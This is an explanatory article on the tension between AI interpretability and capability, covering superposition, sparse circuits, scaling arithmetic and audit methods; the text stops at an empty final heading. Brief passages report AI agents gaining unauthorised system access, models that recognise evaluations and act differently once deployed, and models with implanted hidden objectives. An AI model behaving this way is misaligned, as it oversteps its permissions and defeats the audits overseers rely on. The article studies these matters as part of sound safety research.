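# Transparency and capability in AI models: whether developers can have both

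## What transparency, auditing and capability mean, and the dilemma they create

An AI model's transparency is the extent to which people can find out how it reaches its outputs. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are not very transparent. Their developers can measure what a model does, but they cannot say which internal steps produced most of its answers. Researchers know several ways to make models more transparent, but some of these seem to make a model weaker, slower or more expensive to run. If these drawbacks are large, a developer must choose between making a model transparent and keeping it competitive.

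In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) look back on a summer in which OpenAI's internal AI agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They insist that advances in capability must not reduce "scrutability". Whether developers can meet that demand depends first on what happens inside a language model.

### How a language model computes

A language model predicts how a text continues. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses a table to convert each token into a long list of numbers, called its embedding. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which brings in information from earlier tokens and recombines the numbers. A final step turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

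Weights are the multipliers that the layers apply, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the values that come out, and they change with every input. A typical unit, or neuron, multiplies each incoming activation x by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and outputs zero if the total is negative:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Developers set a model's weights through training, which starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts billions of them to make the right next token more probable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design this procedure but not the behaviours that emerge from it. In an ordinary "dense" network, each neuron connects to thousands of others.

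Anyone who has a model's complete list of weights can run the model and reproduce its behaviour, but the list doesn't explain how the model produces that behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled binary, the machine code a computer runs, which lacks the variable names and comments a programmer would need to understand it.

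There is also a short algebraic way to see the problem, which comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small networks. Suppose the embedding table produces a list of numbers x, and the next step multiplies x by a matrix of weights W. Take any invertible matrix M, use it to scramble x into Mx, and replace W with WM⁻¹. Then

(WM⁻¹)(Mx) = Wx

and the model gives the same output for every possible input, although practically every number in both places has changed. Two quite different lists of weights can therefore describe the same behaviour. A single weight becomes informative only when the reader knows what the values at both ends of the connection stand for.

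### Five concepts in two units

That would be easy to know if each neuron stood for one concept. Elhage and colleagues observe that such neurons seem to be rare in language models, and that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. They attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for different concepts.

Their opening example has five concepts and two units. Picture the two activations as coordinates on a sheet of paper, so that every concept is a direction on the sheet. Two concepts can have an axis each and never disturb one another. When all five concepts are common in the data, that is how the trained network comes out: it represents the two most important and drops the other three. When each concept is absent nine times in ten, training produces something else. All five concepts get a direction, and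 the directions point to the corners of a pentagon. In a regular pentagon the values are these:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To read the concepts back, the network measures how far the current point lies along each direction. If only A is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The cut-off at zero removes the negative readings. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading also removes B and E, leaving only A, at 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the same trade-off in general terms, with the nonlinear step suppressing small interference but also shrinking the genuine values.

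If A and C are both present, their directions add up to a point exactly along B. After the same subtraction, the network registers B, which is absent, and misses both A and C. Superposition is useful only if such collisions are rare. If each of the five concepts appears independently in one input in ten, two or more coincide in about 8% of inputs. If each appears in one in a hundred, that falls to about 0.1%, and the network can represent three extra concepts with very few errors. Many concepts in language are far rarer. Elhage and colleagues note that models have learned about several of them, though their names presumably make up well under one in a million tokens.

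The table shows why the network is hard to inspect. Unit 1 responds to all five concepts, so its activation alone identifies none of them. Measuring activations along directions is better but still risky. If A stood for deception and B for something harmless, B would still produce a reading of 0.31 along the deception direction before any filtering. Elhage and colleagues warn about this kind of check, in which a monitor compares a model's activations with those from known cases of deceptive behaviour.

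Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that full-sized language models face the same constraint, since they have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. They analysed four families of openly available models and found strong superposition in all of them. They also trained toy networks in which they could vary the amount of superposition. At equal width, the networks with more superposition reconstructed their data with less error. Superposition makes a network hard to interpret but probably also helps it perform well, which is the main theoretical reason to expect transparency to reduce capability. This argument is limited because toy networks leave out most of what a language model does. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, also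 note that a neuron can respond to several concepts for reasons other than superposition.

### Routes to a transparent model

One response is to constrain a model's architecture or training so that people can follow its computation. OpenAI did this with small language models by forcing the vast majority of the weights to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, penalizing activations during training eliminates superposition, but the network then performs worse.

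Another response is to leave training alone and explain the finished model afterwards. Such post-hoc methods include LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Most mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a trained network, is also post-hoc. Sengupta and colleagues reserve the label for tools like SHAP, but most mechanistic work so far has also started from finished, dense networks. Mechanistic researchers look for directions that represent concepts, and for circuits, which are small parts of a network that each carry out one identifiable task. They then test a proposed circuit by interfering with it, for example by copying activations from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes.

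That test matters because a post-hoc explanation can be convincing even when it is wrong. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what caused the output. Sengupta and colleagues cite SHAP as a cautionary case, because a developer can rig a model so that SHAP attributes its decisions to innocuous inputs when they actually depend on a sensitive attribute such as race.

The remaining route is to read the model's chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts. It requires no knowledge of the weights, and a person or a second AI model can do the reading. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends the method while granting that it lets some misbehaviour through and may be fragile. OpenAI calls it immediately useful and warns against relying on it fully.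 Much of the recent literature speaks here of monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models.)

Developers can combine these routes. Elhage and colleagues suggest, for instance, training a model to have less superposition and then decoding the rest afterwards.

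Openness is separate from interpretability, though the terms are easily confused. Sengupta and colleagues use "transparency" for access to a model's architecture, training data or parameters, and "interpretability" for how well people understand its internal behaviour. A company can publish every weight, and even the training data, without helping anyone understand why the model gave a particular answer, while a secretive company could in principle understand its model thoroughly. Openness about company practice, such as publishing safety policies or reporting incidents, is also separate from understanding the model. Access still matters to outside auditors, because they cannot examine activations that a developer keeps private, but granting it does not reduce the model's performance.

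### What auditors want to know

An audit is an examination, by the developer or an outsider, of whether a model has dangerous or unwanted properties. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI, distinguishes auditing a model before deployment from monitoring it in use and from investigating an incident afterwards.

Sometimes an auditor wants to know what caused a particular output. If a model recommends refusing a loan, it matters whether the applicant's income or ethnicity led to the recommendation, and the text of the refusal may not show which.

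More often the auditor wants to know what the model would do outside the audit. Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try, and models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise evaluations may appear benign when evaluated and act differently once deployed. Taylor and colleagues report that such behaviour already threatens the validity of some audits. Understanding the model's internals is most appealing here, because no number of passed tests can show that a model lacks a certain kind of circuit. Elhage and colleagues argue that auditors would be much closer to showing this if they could list every concept the network represents.

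The hardest thing to establish is whether a model has a hidden objective. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits Marks and colleagues with introducing the "alignment audit", a systematic investigation into whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing hidden objectives that its developers did not intend. The paper separates detecting such an objective from identifying what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 language models built for auditors to practise on, each implanted with one of 14 troubling behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a geopolitical power. The models do not disclose these behaviours when asked directly.

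Auditors have sources of evidence besides transparency. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists the places where an overseer can look: internal activations, the chain of thought, the system's actions in the outside world, and the messages AI systems send one another. A model's actions can reveal misbehaviour even if nobody understands how the model computes.

### What counts as capability, and as a cost

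Capability is how well a model performs tasks. The easiest measure to compute is prediction loss, the average of −log p over a body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower loss is better. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 1.39 if the model gave it one quarter. Benchmarks measure how many questions or problems from a fixed set a model gets right. A third kind of measure is whether the model can complete work, such as finishing a programming job to a standard a customer would accept.

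One of these measures can change without a similar change in another. OpenAI's experiment with sparse networks, for example, measures capability by loss, but customers pay for completed work. A developer whose model has a modestly higher loss might lose many sales or hardly any, and it is impossible to tell which from the loss figure alone.

The transparency cost is what a developer gives up to make a model transparent. One can state it as lost capability at equal compute, or as extra compute at equal capability. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, gives an example of extra compute, in which a developer can replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller model that reasons for longer. The smaller model is equally capable and easier to monitor, but running it takes more compute overall.

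### The dilemma

With these terms the argument is short:

1. Making a model transparent costs capability.
2. Transparent models are easier to audit, and better audits make AI safer.
3. Competition punishes developers who accept the cost.
4. So the models that companies deploy will be models that nobody can audit well.

The argument has a gap. Premise 2 is only that opaque models are harder to audit than transparent ones, but the conclusion is that auditors of the deployed models will do badly. A model can be harder to audit than its transparent rival and still be auditable enough. To close the gap, a defender has to add that auditors cannot do a good job on opaque models by watching behaviour. The experts AISI interviewed disagree about a similar question, whether monitoring actions and blocking the suspicious ones will be enough to prevent harm.

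People who dispute premise 1 deny that transparency reduces capability much, or at all. Sengupta and colleagues think that models built from separable modules with sparse connections may become transparent "without sacrificing capability", though they also concede that such constraints trade off against raw capacity. Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, expect that removing superposition from a serious language model would greatly reduce its performance, but they leave open that some other architecture might avoid this loss. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the technical paper on OpenAI's sparse networks, partly supports both views, reporting that sparser weights make a model of a given size less capable but easier to interpret, and that larger models improve this tradeoff. How much the premise can support also depends on whether the loss of capability is large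 enough to make a model uncompetitive or small enough for a developer to accept.

Supporters of post-hoc methods reject premise 1 for a simpler reason, which is that explaining a finished model doesn't change its performance. The extra work falls to researchers, who may have to search for an unknown number of concepts among an enormous number of activations. The supporters' optimism then depends on premise 2, because the explanations have to be good enough for an auditor to use.

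Some researchers also doubt Premise 2. Taylor and colleagues consider methods that examine a model's internals promising, but not yet mature enough to make up for the loss of other evidence. Sengupta and colleagues, who favour building models for inspection, worry about "explanation theater", compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny and give auditors false confidence. An auditor who believes such an account may be worse off than one who knows the model is opaque. The second half of the premise is also questionable, since an audit that finds a defect makes nobody safer unless someone is willing and able to hold the model back.

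Premise 3 is about firms and governments. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced models, acknowledges that technical and commercial pressures could take away the insight into models that their written reasoning now gives. Those who reject the premise argue that buyers, insurers and regulators can change what competition rewards. Sengupta and colleagues take this view. They expect companies to resist transparency to protect their intellectual property, and they propose outside audits, public benchmarks and legal mandates to give companies a reason to be transparent.

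In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported, based on the institute's testing of models before release, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The dilemma predicts this trend, but the finding is weaker evidence that competition is the cause, because Taylor and colleagues expect some weakening simply as models grow more capable, whether or not any developer has turned down a more transparent design.

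## Severe and mild costs, and what each would mean for safety

Training searches a set of possible models for one with a low loss. A developer who wants a readable model adds a rule, such as a limit on connections or a ban on superposition, which removes some models from the set. The best remaining model may be as good as the best in the full set, but it cannot be better. How much worse it is, if at all, depends on which models the rule removes.

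A ban on superposition removes a great deal. In the earlier example of five concepts and two units, a network that obeys the ban keeps two concepts and loses three. Liu and colleagues calculate the price for an idealised network that gives each of the m most common concepts its own dimension and ignores the rest. Its loss is proportional to

pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + pₙ

where pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th most common concept and n is the number of concepts. Each rare concept adds almost nothing to the sum, but language has a huge number of them.

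Widening such a network reduces its loss slowly. If frequency falls with rank as 1/i^1.2, the idealised loss falls as m^(−0.2), so doubling the width removes about 13% of it. When Liu and colleagues allowed strong superposition on data of this kind, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, so doubling the width halved it. The network without superposition would need 32 times the width to halve its loss. The loss here counts only errors in representing concepts, so the figures don't transfer directly to language models. A network can also overlap some concepts and drop others, which *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls partial representation. A developer might therefore allow a little superposition and avoid some of the extra loss.

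A wider model also doesn't necessarily need proportionally more compute. Elhage and colleagues point out that compute depends on the number of arithmetic operations, not the number of units. In a mixture-of-experts model, the units sit in blocks and only a few blocks run on any input, so a developer can add units without adding as many operations. At the extreme, a model would use operations only on active units. A developer could then split every shared unit into dedicated ones without using more compute, and superposition would probably stop being worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues think this extreme is too optimistic, but how much a ban would burden developers still depends on the architecture as well as on the data.

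### When a simple model does as well

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She draws mainly on structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful in themselves, such as age or number of previous arrests. On such data, she argues, short lists of rules often do about as well as neural networks. In a project she worked on to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team correct the data and discover false assumptions, and the most accurate models they ended up with were simple.

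Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. From data on Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS learned this alternative:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
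3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports an average accuracy of 66.5% for its rule lists over ten test sets, against 66.0% for COMPAS. The standard deviations are nearly two percentage points, so the two are about equally accurate.

The rule list's tie with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks, because COMPAS may not have been a very complicated model. Rudin notes that experts designed it without standard machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could interpret the model if the company published it. She also observes that interpretable methods predict rearrest about as accurately as standard machine-learning methods, which is a more useful comparison here.

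Rudin attributes such ties to the number of good models available. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls all the models that fit a dataset about equally well the "Rashomon set", adapting a term from the statistician Leo Breiman. If the set is large, it is more likely to include a simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that chance in the data tends to enlarge the set, based on proofs for specific cases. Rearrest presumably depends a good deal on chance, so many models predict it about equally well, and none much better. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), accuracy and interpretability conflict only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

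Restricting a learner to interpretable models can even improve accuracy. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) leave interpretability undefined and assume only that somebody has marked some of the available models as interpretable. They then examine what happens when a learner must choose among those models. They split a model's error into its error on the training data and the additional error on new cases. If the learner always finds the best fit, the restriction can only raise the training error or leave it unchanged. But a restricted learner has less freedom to fit accidents of its data, so the additional error may be smaller.

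Suppose an unrestricted learner gets 10% of its training cases wrong and has an error rate 8 percentage points higher on new ones, while a restricted learner gets 13% wrong and has an error rate 2 points higher on new ones. The restricted learner is more accurate on new cases, with 15% errors against 18%. By the standard bound, the gap between training error and error on new cases shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times as much data would make it ten times smaller for both learners. If their training error rates stayed the same, the unrestricted learner would then be more accurate, with 10.8% errors against 13.2%. Both sides of the old dispute can therefore be right, depending on the amount of data and on how well the restricted models fit.

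Dziugaite and colleagues also describe how a readable model can be just as accurate as a less readable one but take too much computation to find. One example is a rule of the form "X or Y or Z", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. People can read such a rule, but no efficient algorithm can always find a good one unless a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory is true. A learner can efficiently find an equivalent rule in a longer form, but that form may combine a very large number of three-way alternatives. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are eight million candidate alternatives.

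### From tables to language

Rudin's argument applies only in part to language models. Text has no columns with ready-made meanings, so a model must learn its own concepts. This alone doesn't defeat her case, because *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes image-recognition networks that work by comparison with known cases and match the accuracy of unconstrained networks. But the same survey's rule of thumb for recognising a large Rashomon set is that very different algorithms perform alike on the data, and they don't perform alike on language. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that LSTMs, an older kind of network, needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers, the design behind today's language models, to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

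Different versions of the transformer perform much more alike, so there may well be many equally good transformers. But their number alone doesn't guarantee that any of them is easy to read. The scrambling trick from the previous section turns one model into endlessly many with identical outputs, none of them easier to read than the original.

Language models are also harder to make simple. A person can hold four rules in mind, but an accurate language model has to encode information about vast numbers of people, places and phrases, so it cannot be short. A readable language model would have to be a large model built from parts that people can understand one at a time. The COMPAS comparison provides no evidence either way on whether such a model could be equally accurate.

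The statistical benefit of a restriction probably shrinks too. Gundlach and colleagues note that overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data, is minimal when training on large amounts of web text. A restriction then has little overfitting to prevent, and any loss of fit reduces performance by almost the full amount. We should therefore expect a constraint to make language models in particular perform worse. Theory doesn't tell us how much worse, and the amount may change as models grow.

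### How the cost can change with scale

A language model's loss falls in a regular way as its developer spends more compute on training. A common approximation is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. E is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. If α is 0.05, using ten times the compute reduces the loss above E by about 11%.

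A transparent model could fall short of this curve in several ways. For each, the table gives the transparent model's loss and its compute multiple, which is how many times more compute the model needs to match an ordinary model trained with C operations.

| Shape of the cost | Loss of the transparent model | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Constant multiple | E + A·(C/k)^(−α) | k at every scale |
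| Fixed loss gap | E + d + A·C^(−α) | Grows, then becomes infinite |
| Smaller exponent | E + A·C^(−β), with β below α | C^(α/β − 1), which keeps growing |

With a constant multiple, the transparent model behaves like an ordinary one trained on a smaller budget. It can be hard to tell from the loss how much smaller that budget is. At α = 0.05, a multiple of 1.3 raises the part of the loss above E by 1.3%, and a multiple of 300 raises it by only a third.

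If the loss gap is fixed, the transparent model needs a growing multiple of the ordinary model's compute to match it as the ordinary model improves. With a gap d of 0.05 and the same α, the multiple is about 2.8 when the ordinary model's loss is 1.0 above E, and about 8.2 when it is 0.5 above E. Once the ordinary model's loss is within 0.05 of E, the transparent model can't match it with any amount of compute.

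With a smaller exponent, the transparent model improves more slowly at every scale. If A and E are the same for both models, the transparent model needs C^(α/β) operations to match the loss of an ordinary model that uses C, which is C^(α/β − 1) times as many. If α is 0.050 and β is 0.048, α/β − 1 is 1/24. The multiple is then 10^(21/24), or about 7.5, when the ordinary model uses 10^21 operations, and 10^(26/24), or about 12, when it uses 10^26.

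In this example, the growth rate of the multiple is more reliable than its size. The example uses equal values of A for convenience, which makes the two curves meet at a training run of a single operation. If they met at 10^18 operations instead, the multiple at 10^26 would be about 2.2, but it would still rise by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute.

Such a small difference in exponents is hard to detect. Between 10^18 and 10^21 operations, it changes the ratio between the two models' losses above E by only 1.4%. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports a small, fixed cost for its readable models, based on training runs that span three orders of magnitude of compute. Even for a plain transformer, its 90% confidence interval for the exponent extends 0.002 in each direction, as much as the whole difference in the example.

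Past changes to language models give some idea of which shape to expect. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four later improvements to the transformer and found almost the same exponent, which means the improvements helped by a roughly constant multiple. The change from LSTMs to transformers did alter the exponent. Its benefit grew from 7.9 to 29 times within their experiments, and they extrapolate it to about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fits statistical models to published systems, found that changing exponents had contributed little to progress. This record suggests that most modifications help or hurt by a constant multiple, but that a change of basic architecture can alter the exponent. A strict ban on superposition might also alter it, since superposition changes how fast loss falls with width in the toy networks of Liu and colleagues.

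### From a multiple to a delay

A developer with k times the usual budget could pay a compute multiple of k at once. One without the money has to wait until that much compute becomes affordable. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, use "effective compute" for the amount of training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If effective compute grows g-fold each year, it grows by a factor of g^t in t years. Setting g^t equal to k gives the delay:

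t = ln k / ln g

With fourfold growth a year, a multiple of 1.3 costs about ten weeks and a multiple of 300 about four years.

Actual growth is probably faster than fourfold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. For software, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from two to fifty. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects lower estimates of roughly three to four times a year. Multiplying fivefold compute growth by threefold or tenfold software progress gives total growth of 15 or 50 times a year.

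| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay if k = 1.3 | Delay if k = 12 | Delay if k = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 10 weeks | 1.8 years | 4.1 years |
| 15 times | 5 weeks | 11 months | 2.1 years |
| 50 times | 3.5 weeks | 8 months | 1.5 years |

The higher growth rates may be too high for this purpose. Ho thinks that part of the measured gain in software appears only because training runs have become larger, and he notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Fast growth is also less reassuring than the table suggests, because it shortens the wait but leaves the transparent model just as far behind its rival in effective compute on any given day.

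Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of how long a delay a developer can tolerate. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. At the growth rates in the table, four months corresponds to a multiple between about 1.6 and 3.7. A transparent model with a smaller multiple would be closer to the frontier than those models were. This comparison is generous, since people accept weaker open-weight models partly because they can run and modify them. A transparent model would need another attraction, such as being easier to audit.

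Running costs may limit developers more than training costs, because a developer pays them on every query. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* measures lost performance by the extra compute a model needs to make up for it when answering. Leike, an alignment researcher, thinks that even 10% more compute might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch easily. A design that took modestly more compute to train could still be uncompetitive if each answer took twice as much.

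### What each kind of cost would mean for safety

The transparency cost is part of what researchers call the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, defines this as the extra cost of ensuring a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. In the best case, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. In the worst case, aligning the system destroys all its performance. A mild transparency cost is close to the best case, though competition could still stop a developer from accepting it voluntarily.

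If the cost is mild, regulators can reasonably demand transparency and expect an explanation from any developer who sells an opaque model. For some high-stakes decisions, Rudin proposes that no company should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. For language models, "equally well" would have to be read loosely, because even at a multiple of 1.3 the transparent model performs slightly worse. A regulator could, for instance, require the transparent design whenever its multiple is below 1.5.

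Rudin's weaker proposal is that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate the interpretable methods are. This would suit language models better at present, because it would require developers to try the alternatives and would produce the measurements that a stricter rule needs. She concedes that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

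If the cost is severe, a developer who accepts it alone falls behind, and customers move to opaque models. That developer's product may be safer, but the systems most people use are no safer than before. A government could require transparency from every developer. But if transparent models need 300 times as much compute, and the compute used to train models grows fourfold each year, the rule would set the most capable models back by about four years. People who welcome that delay for its own sake should defend the rule as a slowdown, since most of its effect would come from holding back capability and would occur even if nobody inspected the models.

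Transparent models would still be useful for research, even if they performed badly. Elhage and colleagues suggest that researchers could see which concepts a model without superposition represents, and use that to check methods meant for ordinary models. Leike argues that AI systems doing alignment research could bear costs ten or even a hundred times higher, because they don't compete for customers. In his example, the research costs 1% as much as developing the next AI system. An added cost of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a developer could still afford.

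Transparent models also suit narrow, high-stakes decisions. In her work on criminal justice, healthcare and credit risk, Rudin had not yet found a case that required a complete black box. A court that wants to predict rearrest doesn't need a model that can also write software. Transparency can severely reduce the capability of a general-purpose model while barely affecting a specialised one, so a regulator could ban opaque models in the courtroom without deciding how to regulate chatbots.

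A transparency penalty that grows with scale is the riskiest kind, because early measurements make it look mild. Suppose LSTMs had been readable and transformers opaque. A regulator relying on the small experiments of Gundlach and colleagues might have estimated that readability required about eight times the compute. By their extrapolation, that multiple would have been nearly ten times higher at the scale of 2017. Companies committed to the readable design would have fallen further behind with each generation, and the pressure to abandon it would have grown just as the models became more powerful. A rule based on measured penalties therefore needs fresh measurements at each new scale. The penalty can also shrink if a readable design adds a component of nearly fixed size, which matters less as the rest of the model grows.

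### Safer because readable, or safer because weaker

A developer facing a compute multiple of 12 might spend the same amount training an opaque model and a transparent one, then count the serious incidents each causes. If the opaque model causes ten per million tasks and the transparent one causes five, transparency seems to have halved the harm.

But the transparent model is also less capable, and a less capable model may cause less harm because it can do less. To separate the two effects, the developer trains another opaque model on a twelfth of the budget, which makes it about as capable as the transparent one. Suppose this second opaque model causes six incidents per million tasks. Then lower capability accounts for four of the five incidents avoided, and transparency for one. The developer could have avoided those four by training only the second opaque model, which would have saved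 eleven-twelfths of the budget.

Comparing more and less transparent models at equal capability isolates the effect of transparency. We can see what a developer gives up by choosing transparency, and what users get, by comparing the models at equal spending. An argument for transparency needs both comparisons, because a large benefit at equal capability is of little practical use if nobody can afford the model.

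Matching two models on average loss may not be enough to compare their safety fairly. A transparent model without superposition drops the rarest concepts first, while a smaller ordinary model may keep many of them in a less precise form. Instructions for making a pathogen are rare in ordinary text, so the transparent model could look safer because it never learned them, even at the same loss. A fair test would match the models on the particular skills that make harm possible. It would also compare auditors who can see the transparent model's readable parts with auditors who can't, to check whether reading the model helps them find more faults.

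The choice of comparison matters more when the cost multiple is larger. At 1.3, an opaque model with the same budget as the transparent one is nearly the same as an opaque model with the same capability, so the two comparisons give almost the same answer. At 300, those two opaque models are years of progress apart. A developer who compared at equal spending could then report a large gain in safety mostly because the transparent model is less capable, with very little of the gain due to anyone having read it.

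## Models designed to be readable from the start

To measure the transparency cost, somebody has to build a transparent model. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tried to do so by changing a single formula, the one that converts a neuron's total input into its activation. Their softmax linear unit multiplies each neuron's input by a share that depends on how large the other neurons' inputs are:

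activationᵢ = xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ))

Suppose three neurons receive inputs of 3, 1 and 0, and their shares are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Multiplying each input by its share gives activations of 2.53, 0.11 and 0. The strongest neuron keeps most of its value, while the second loses nearly all of its value. This pushes the network to represent each text input with a few strongly active neurons, which makes it harder for concepts to share neurons. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, credit the change with increasing the fraction of neurons that respond to a single understandable concept, without making the model worse at predicting text.

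The formula provides only partial transparency because it shrinks weak activations without removing them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) point out in *Sparse Transformer* that a neuron can still respond to several concepts, some too faintly for an observer to notice. In their own small model, which they trained on children's stories, only the eight most active neurons in a layer keep their activations for each token, and the rest are set to zero.

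To test the result, Korznikov and colleagues had a second language model describe what activated each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, then use the description to guess which new passages would activate the same neuron. The guesses were right 87% of the time for the strict model and 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss, compared with 50% by chance. The strict model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to reach that loss. The researchers hope mixture-of-experts designs can supply the extra neurons with little extra compute.

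Even with this cut-off, each neuron is connected to every number in its input list. Someone who knows what a neuron responds to may therefore still be unable to follow how the model computes that response.

### Removing almost every connection

In November 2025, OpenAI restricted the connections within small language models that it trained on Python code. After every training step, the software keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix held the weights 0.90, −0.70, 0.05 and −0.02, and the rule kept half of them, it would become 0.90, −0.70, 0 and 0. A weight set to zero can come back if a later step makes it one of the largest.

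Training begins with all the weights in use, and the team usually tightens the limit on nonzero weights over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero by the end. The team can make such a model much wider without giving it more nonzero weights, which reduces the need for concepts to share neurons. The team also sets a milder limit on activations, keeping about a quarter of them at each point.

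The surviving weights are still too many to read at once, so the team looked for the parts of the model that perform particular tasks. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some Python code. In one, the model must choose whether to end a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it must determine from earlier code whether a variable holds a set or a string.

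To find the circuit for a task, the team attached an on-off switch to every node. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which layers read and write information. A separate training procedure then adjusted the switches, without changing the model's weights, to find the fewest nodes that could still do the task. A switched-off node stays at its average activation over the training data, so it carries no information about the current input. The target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

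*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that circuits from sparse models had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models with the same overall loss. The models compared were equally capable, but if the same amount were spent on each, the dense model would be much more capable.

### How the model closes a quote

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to draw on a whiteboard. It works in two steps.

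In the first layer, two neurons respond to the token that opens the string. One is active for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it distinguishes the two types.

The second step happens in layer 10, in an attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each earlier token, the head has a key, which determines how much attention the token gets, and a value, which the head passes on. Here the quote detector supplies the key and the quote type supplies the value. The head therefore attends to the opening quote rather than the words inside the string, and copies the quote's type to the end, where the model predicts the matching quote.

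The team found that a circuit still performs its task when every other node is fixed at its average, and that the model does much worse at the task when only the circuit's nodes are disabled. This is good evidence that the circuits are faithful, but the test is fairly lenient. A stricter test would give the supposedly irrelevant nodes activations from random other texts instead of their averages, and the team found in early experiments that this was much harder to pass.

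The circuit's main components aren't dedicated entirely to quotes either. The circuit uses nine of their 41 connections to the rest of the network. Only some of the circuit's nodes mean the same thing throughout the training data.

### Predicting a failure from the weights

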